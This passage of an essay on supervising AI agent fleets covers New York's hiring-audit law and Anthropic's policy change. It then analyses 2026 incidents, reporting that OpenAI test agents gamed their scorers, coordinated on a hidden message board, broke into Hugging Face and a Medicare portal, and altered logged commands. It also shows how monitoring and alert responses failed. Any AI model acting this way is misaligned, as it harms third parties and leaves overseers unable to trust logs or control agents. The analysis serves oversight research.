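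The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have emailed their notices or posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these conditions. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply. *Null Compliance* uses its title phrase for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a company is complying.

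This definition lets an employer use a human reviewer to avoid a system-level duty. Suppose the retailer's agents score applicants in New York and a recruiter reads the scores. If the retailer says she gives the score no more weight than the CV, the retailer needs no audit, even if she nearly always follows the score. A regulator could check that claim only by looking at her decisions.

The audits that employers posted contained 386 comparisons between groups. Only nine showed a group's selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's, the usual warning level in US discrimination law. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit biased tools, but a published audit could help somebody sue the employer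 under other laws, so employers have an incentive to publish only good results.

The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The students also searched only a few months after the law took effect, so one might have expected employers to improve later.

Two years on, the state's chief auditor, the Comptroller, found that enforcement was still weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints,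 but the city's hotline misrouted 75% of test calls about hiring tools. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking some companies to demonstrate their tools.

The maximum fine is 1,500 dollars a day, or 547,500 dollars a year for a single continuing violation. If the department caught only one violation in 17, an employer that broke the law all year could expect to pay about 32,000 dollars. A discrimination lawsuit could cost the employer far more, so a cautious lawyer might advise risking the fine.

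### A company that rewrote its own duty

A duty that a company sets for itself is weaker still, because the company can change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets voluntary rules for the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

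Anthropic made this change openly, and the new version commits it to publishing reports on risk. Keeping the pledge on its website with no intention of honouring it would have been harder to criticise and more dangerous. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little if its rivals carried on. But a promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing hard, and the new exception covers many of those cases.

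California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it lets them amend those frameworks, and so withdraw promises, if they publish the new version and their reasons. To prevent developers from withdrawing the most important promises, legislators would have to write those promises into law.

### What inspectors would need to measure

Bennear could test the planning laws because regulators already had figures on toxic releases from thousands of plants. An inspector could track the retailer's common mistakes by sampling refunds each year, but rare harms are harder to track. If one action in 100,000 leaks a customer's private details, a fleet that takes 600 actions an hour for 2,000 hours a year will cause about 12 leaks a year. A fall from 12 leaks to 8 might mean the retailer's plan is working, but chance alone could easily produce it.

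The retailer's record on common mistakes won't show whether planning prevents leaks. The National Academies make a similar point about offshore drilling, where reducing everyday injuries may do little to prevent an explosion. To judge the effect on leaks, a regulator would need reports from many companies, including those without a planning duty.

### Who could judge the plan?

Britain and Norway require offshore operators to justify their safety plans before they start work, and their regulators employ many technical experts to review the plans. The US pipeline regulator reviews plans later and needs fewer experts. It has had to make its requirements more detailed, partly because it was worried about some operators' safety performance. British and Norwegian regulators have avoided adding too much detail because they fear companies would take less responsibility for safety.

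Approving plans before launch would take a lot of work for agents, because their models change so often. Suppose 1,000 companies run large fleets, each replaces its model three times a year, and an expert needs three days to review each change. The reviews would take 9,000 days a year, the work of about 41 full-time experts. A large country could hire that many, although AI companies would compete for them. Reviewing a sample of plans after launch would take fewer experts but would leave some bad plans in use for months. New York's experience suggests that neither approach will achieve much if the inspectors can't recognise a bad audit.

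### What the logs can prove

A fleet of agents should be easier to inspect than a mine, because software can record every action, but inspectors may find it harder to get access to the records. Most New York employers lease their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide many questions, including how to get access and what evidence to collect. The evidence about the retailer's agents would also be split, because the retailer would have records of what they did and the vendor would have the model's test results.

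An auditor who gets the logs may still have to work out how a tool scored each applicant. *Pramana* (2026) proposes that agents record each claim and its source at the time they make the claim. If an agent refused a refund because the parcel had arrived, the auditor could then check the courier's record that the agent relied on. The proposal doesn't guarantee that the source was right.

### Fines and honest reports

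Low fines make it cheap to ignore a duty, but harsh enforcement can backfire. After a mining disaster in New South Wales, inspectors switched from their traditional advice and persuasion to much tougher enforcement. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the role of trust*, found that the old approach could bring inspectors too close to the industry, but that the new one could be just as counterproductive. One likely reason is that people who fear prosecution tell inspectors less.

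This matters for a fleet because much of what a regulator knows about rare faults will come from the companies themselves. If the retailer faces the same fine whether it reports a leak or hides it, and has a fair chance of keeping the leak secret, it will be tempted to say nothing. A regulator could impose a small penalty for a leak the retailer reports promptly and a much larger one for a leak it conceals.

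### Managers who don't believe in the plan

Some of the retailer's controls would work even if its managers thought them pointless. A payment system that blocks refunds above 200 euros blocks them at every branch, whereas a safety rule in a mine often depends on somebody following it. The retailer should therefore have less trouble than the mining company in applying the same standard everywhere.

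But people set the cap and can raise it, and they also decide what to do about alerts. One manager might ask why an alert keeps appearing, while another might tell the supervisor to clear them all by the end of her shift. If the supervisor expects trouble for pausing the fleet at a busy time, she will pause it less often, and the monthly figures may look better as a result. An auditor who reads only the retailer's procedures will see no difference between the two managers. The auditor would learn more from private interviews with supervisors and from records of who paused the fleet and what happened to them afterwards.

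### Can a management duty reassure people falsely?

Ben Green's complaint that a nominal reviewer makes bad software acceptable could also apply to a nominal plan. New York's law required employers to measure and publish disparities in their hiring software's results, but let them keep using a tool with poor results. When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their software wasn't sexist or racist. A job seeker who saw that an employer's tool had undergone an "independent bias audit" might have trusted it more than she should have.

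An audit could mislead more people than a reviewer does. The supervisor's hurried click makes one refund look carefully considered, while a certificate for the retailer's whole fleet could do the same for all 1.2 million actions the fleet takes in a year. Edelman's research suggests that the certificate may reassure judges as well as customers.

Defenders of system-level duties can reasonably reply that a plan contains claims outsiders can test, such as a cap on refunds. Because employers had published their audits, the Comptroller could recheck them and show that the city had missed most of the problems. Some duties to plan have also evidently reduced harm, since Bennear found a real difference in reported pollution. There is little evidence that hurried approvals protect anybody.

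This answer works for duties that somebody enforces and tests, but not for a bare duty to write a plan or commission an audit. Testing is also not unique to system-level oversight, because a regulator could plant faulty actions among those a supervisor is asked to approve. Legislators could reduce the risk of false reassurance by forbidding companies to advertise an audit without stating what it tested and what it found. An inspector could ask whether the risk analysis has ever led the retailer to do something expensive that it would rather have avoided, such as running 30 agents instead of 50 in the weeks before Christmas.

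## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about supervision

Three incidents in 2026 show how supervision worked, or failed, when agents did serious things that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, malicious code reached somebody outside the institute, who rejected it. Much of the evidence comes from the organisations involved, but it shows when people noticed and what they did next, with dates and sometimes times to the minute.

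### Warnings before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Nobody approved individual actions. Staff had set the tasks and limits beforehand and relied on security tools to alert them to trouble, so this was on-the-loop oversight as the expert group defines it.

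*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score their work, and went to Hugging Face for clues about it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

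OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this behaviour well before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in a training run began leaving messages on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

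On 5 July, after a shared service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the agents' credentials. OpenAI allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June seems the most instructive. The responders noticed the behaviour, identified the test responsible and could have stopped it, but they judged the behaviour tolerable. In many experiments on automation bias, by contrast, people fail to notice an error. More alerts wouldn't have helped unless somebody had changed the rule for responding to them.

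OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Previously, they could let a run continue unless they saw a good reason to stop it. The new rule would probably have led to a pause after the 27 June alert, because that alert was genuine. The rule will work only if false alarms are fairly rare, since a team that has to pause its research several times a day will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly.

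OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm it because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident. The account of who noticed what inside OpenAI therefore comes mainly from the company's own report.

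Removing the unsolved tasks before launch might have prevented more than faster monitoring would have. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may be very hard rather than impossible, but removing all 198 would have taken away much of the agents' reason to look for another way to pass.

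### Who stopped the agents

Early on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. The biggest interruption to the attack may therefore have been unrelated to supervision.

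Hugging Face stopped the remaining agents on 13 July by cutting off their access. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first loss of data, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. But noze reports that the company's security tools had produced signals during the attack, and nobody had prioritized them highly enough or connected them in time. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

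The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with this kind of test.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI made the connection only after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its systems. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, nine days after the first breach and a week after Hugging Face ended the attack.

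On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account. The retailer's fleet would take about 3,300 actions over the same period. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem and to pause the activity within another 30 unless they can rule out a problem. The retailer's agents would take another 600 actions in that hour.

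### Could anyone have read the record?

A few people also could not have read all the agents' transcripts by hand afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each contained only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents for most of the reading, at a cost of about 400,000 dollars in computing credits that OpenAI provided. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, so the findings are less certain than those from a smaller incident would be.

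The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with this finding unless the two reports describe different logs. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, a supervisor who relies on a log needs to know whether the agents can change it.

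Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which would have taken nearly 300 hours to read by hand at a minute per event. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. The company had to switch to a model it could run itself, and it now advises others to have one ready before an incident.

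### The breach that nobody saw

The Medicare breach caused less damage than the attack on Hugging Face but took far longer to discover. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When the statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. No published account mentions anyone stopping the agent, so it presumably stopped when it had completed its task.

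OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of old runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, according to Australian government papers released on 23 November and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

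OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovering the breach and sending its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company should have informed the people affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

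The same review has led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide. It covers runs going back to November 2025 and costs more than 500,000 dollars a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Few companies could afford to search their agents' records on that scale.

OpenAI appears to have become faster at reporting incidents since then. Kwon told the inquiry that staff now monitor training in real time, and that this had let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours (*OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, from KBC). The gap between the Medicare breach and the email was 12 weeks, but the 48-hour figure is the company's own and comes from a single case.

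### Times to detection

| What the agents did | Who noticed | Time until they noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another, from 12 May | An OpenAI team | About two weeks | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, but agents set up a new board on 8 July |
| Took control of a shared OpenAI service, 26 June | OpenAI's responders | Nine days | OpenAI took the service offline |
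| Broke into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | At most two and a half days | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face cut off the rest |
| The same attack | OpenAI | Nine days | It was already over |
| Broke into the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to eight weeks | Probably the end of the task |

These times are probably much longer than usual, because people rarely publish incidents that they catch early. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, and supervisors stop 90 of them within minutes, notice five after several days and never notice the other five. If only the five slow discoveries become public, readers will conclude that supervision takes days, although it usually took minutes. The five unnoticed cases would bias the public record in the opposite direction.

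The incidents don't provide a failure rate for ordinary deployments either. About 1,200 of at least 20,000 agents used the main message board, which suggests a rate of no more than 6%. But that figure comes from one test of a persistent research model, with many impossible tasks and none of OpenAI's usual protections against dangerous cyber activity. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The retailer's agents would have different tasks and incentives, so the retailer can't use either result to estimate how often they would misbehave.

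### A maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute's case is the clearest example of a person in the loop stopping an agent. During 122 test runs, malicious code was rejected by an outside maintainer, who helps decide which changes a software project accepts. The code couldn't enter the project without the maintainer's approval, whereas Hugging Face had to notice its attackers and remove them.

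Unlike the retailer's supervisor, maintainers usually know their project well, judge one change at a time and have no duty to keep a stranger's agents busy. But a single rejection can't show how often maintainers catch such code. A project that received hundreds of agent-written changes a day might soon have the same problem as a supervisor with 600 approvals an hour.

In both this case and the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders stopped agents that their operators hadn't stopped. The retailer could therefore give customers and suppliers a direct line to someone who can pause the fleet. A supplier who receives the same order ten times may notice the problem before the supervisor does, but the supplier's warning won't help much if it sits in a general inbox over a weekend.

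### Pauses as acts of command

After the attack, OpenAI's leaders made several decisions that belong to the human-in-command tier. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved. But on 29 July it found another version from the same family and had to shut that down too, which shows that an order to stop everything works only if somebody knows everything that is running.

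These decisions depended on information that had moved slowly through the company. When OpenAI allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board, although other staff had seen agents using one. The message board was the best reason to keep the tests closed, which those leaders had the authority to do.

The later pauses were broader. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The announcement came four weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and nearly three months after the internal team's first sighting.

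In September the company also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, the trigger was an agent that got around internet restrictions in a training run on 20 September, which would mean that leaders acted within five days. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer, which would mean that leaders took much longer to act.

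OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the best-timed example. In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised on 28 September. OpenAI's leaders therefore knew about the problem before the public used the model, and they acted on it even though a delay could cost the company money.

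But withholding a release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the model that drove most of that attack was never meant for the public. The harm happened during testing, when a company expects to learn whether a release is safe. The retailer would face the same problem if it tested its agents with access to real bank accounts and customers' addresses. Its manager could read the results and sensibly decide against a launch, but by then the agents might already have transferred money and emailed customers.
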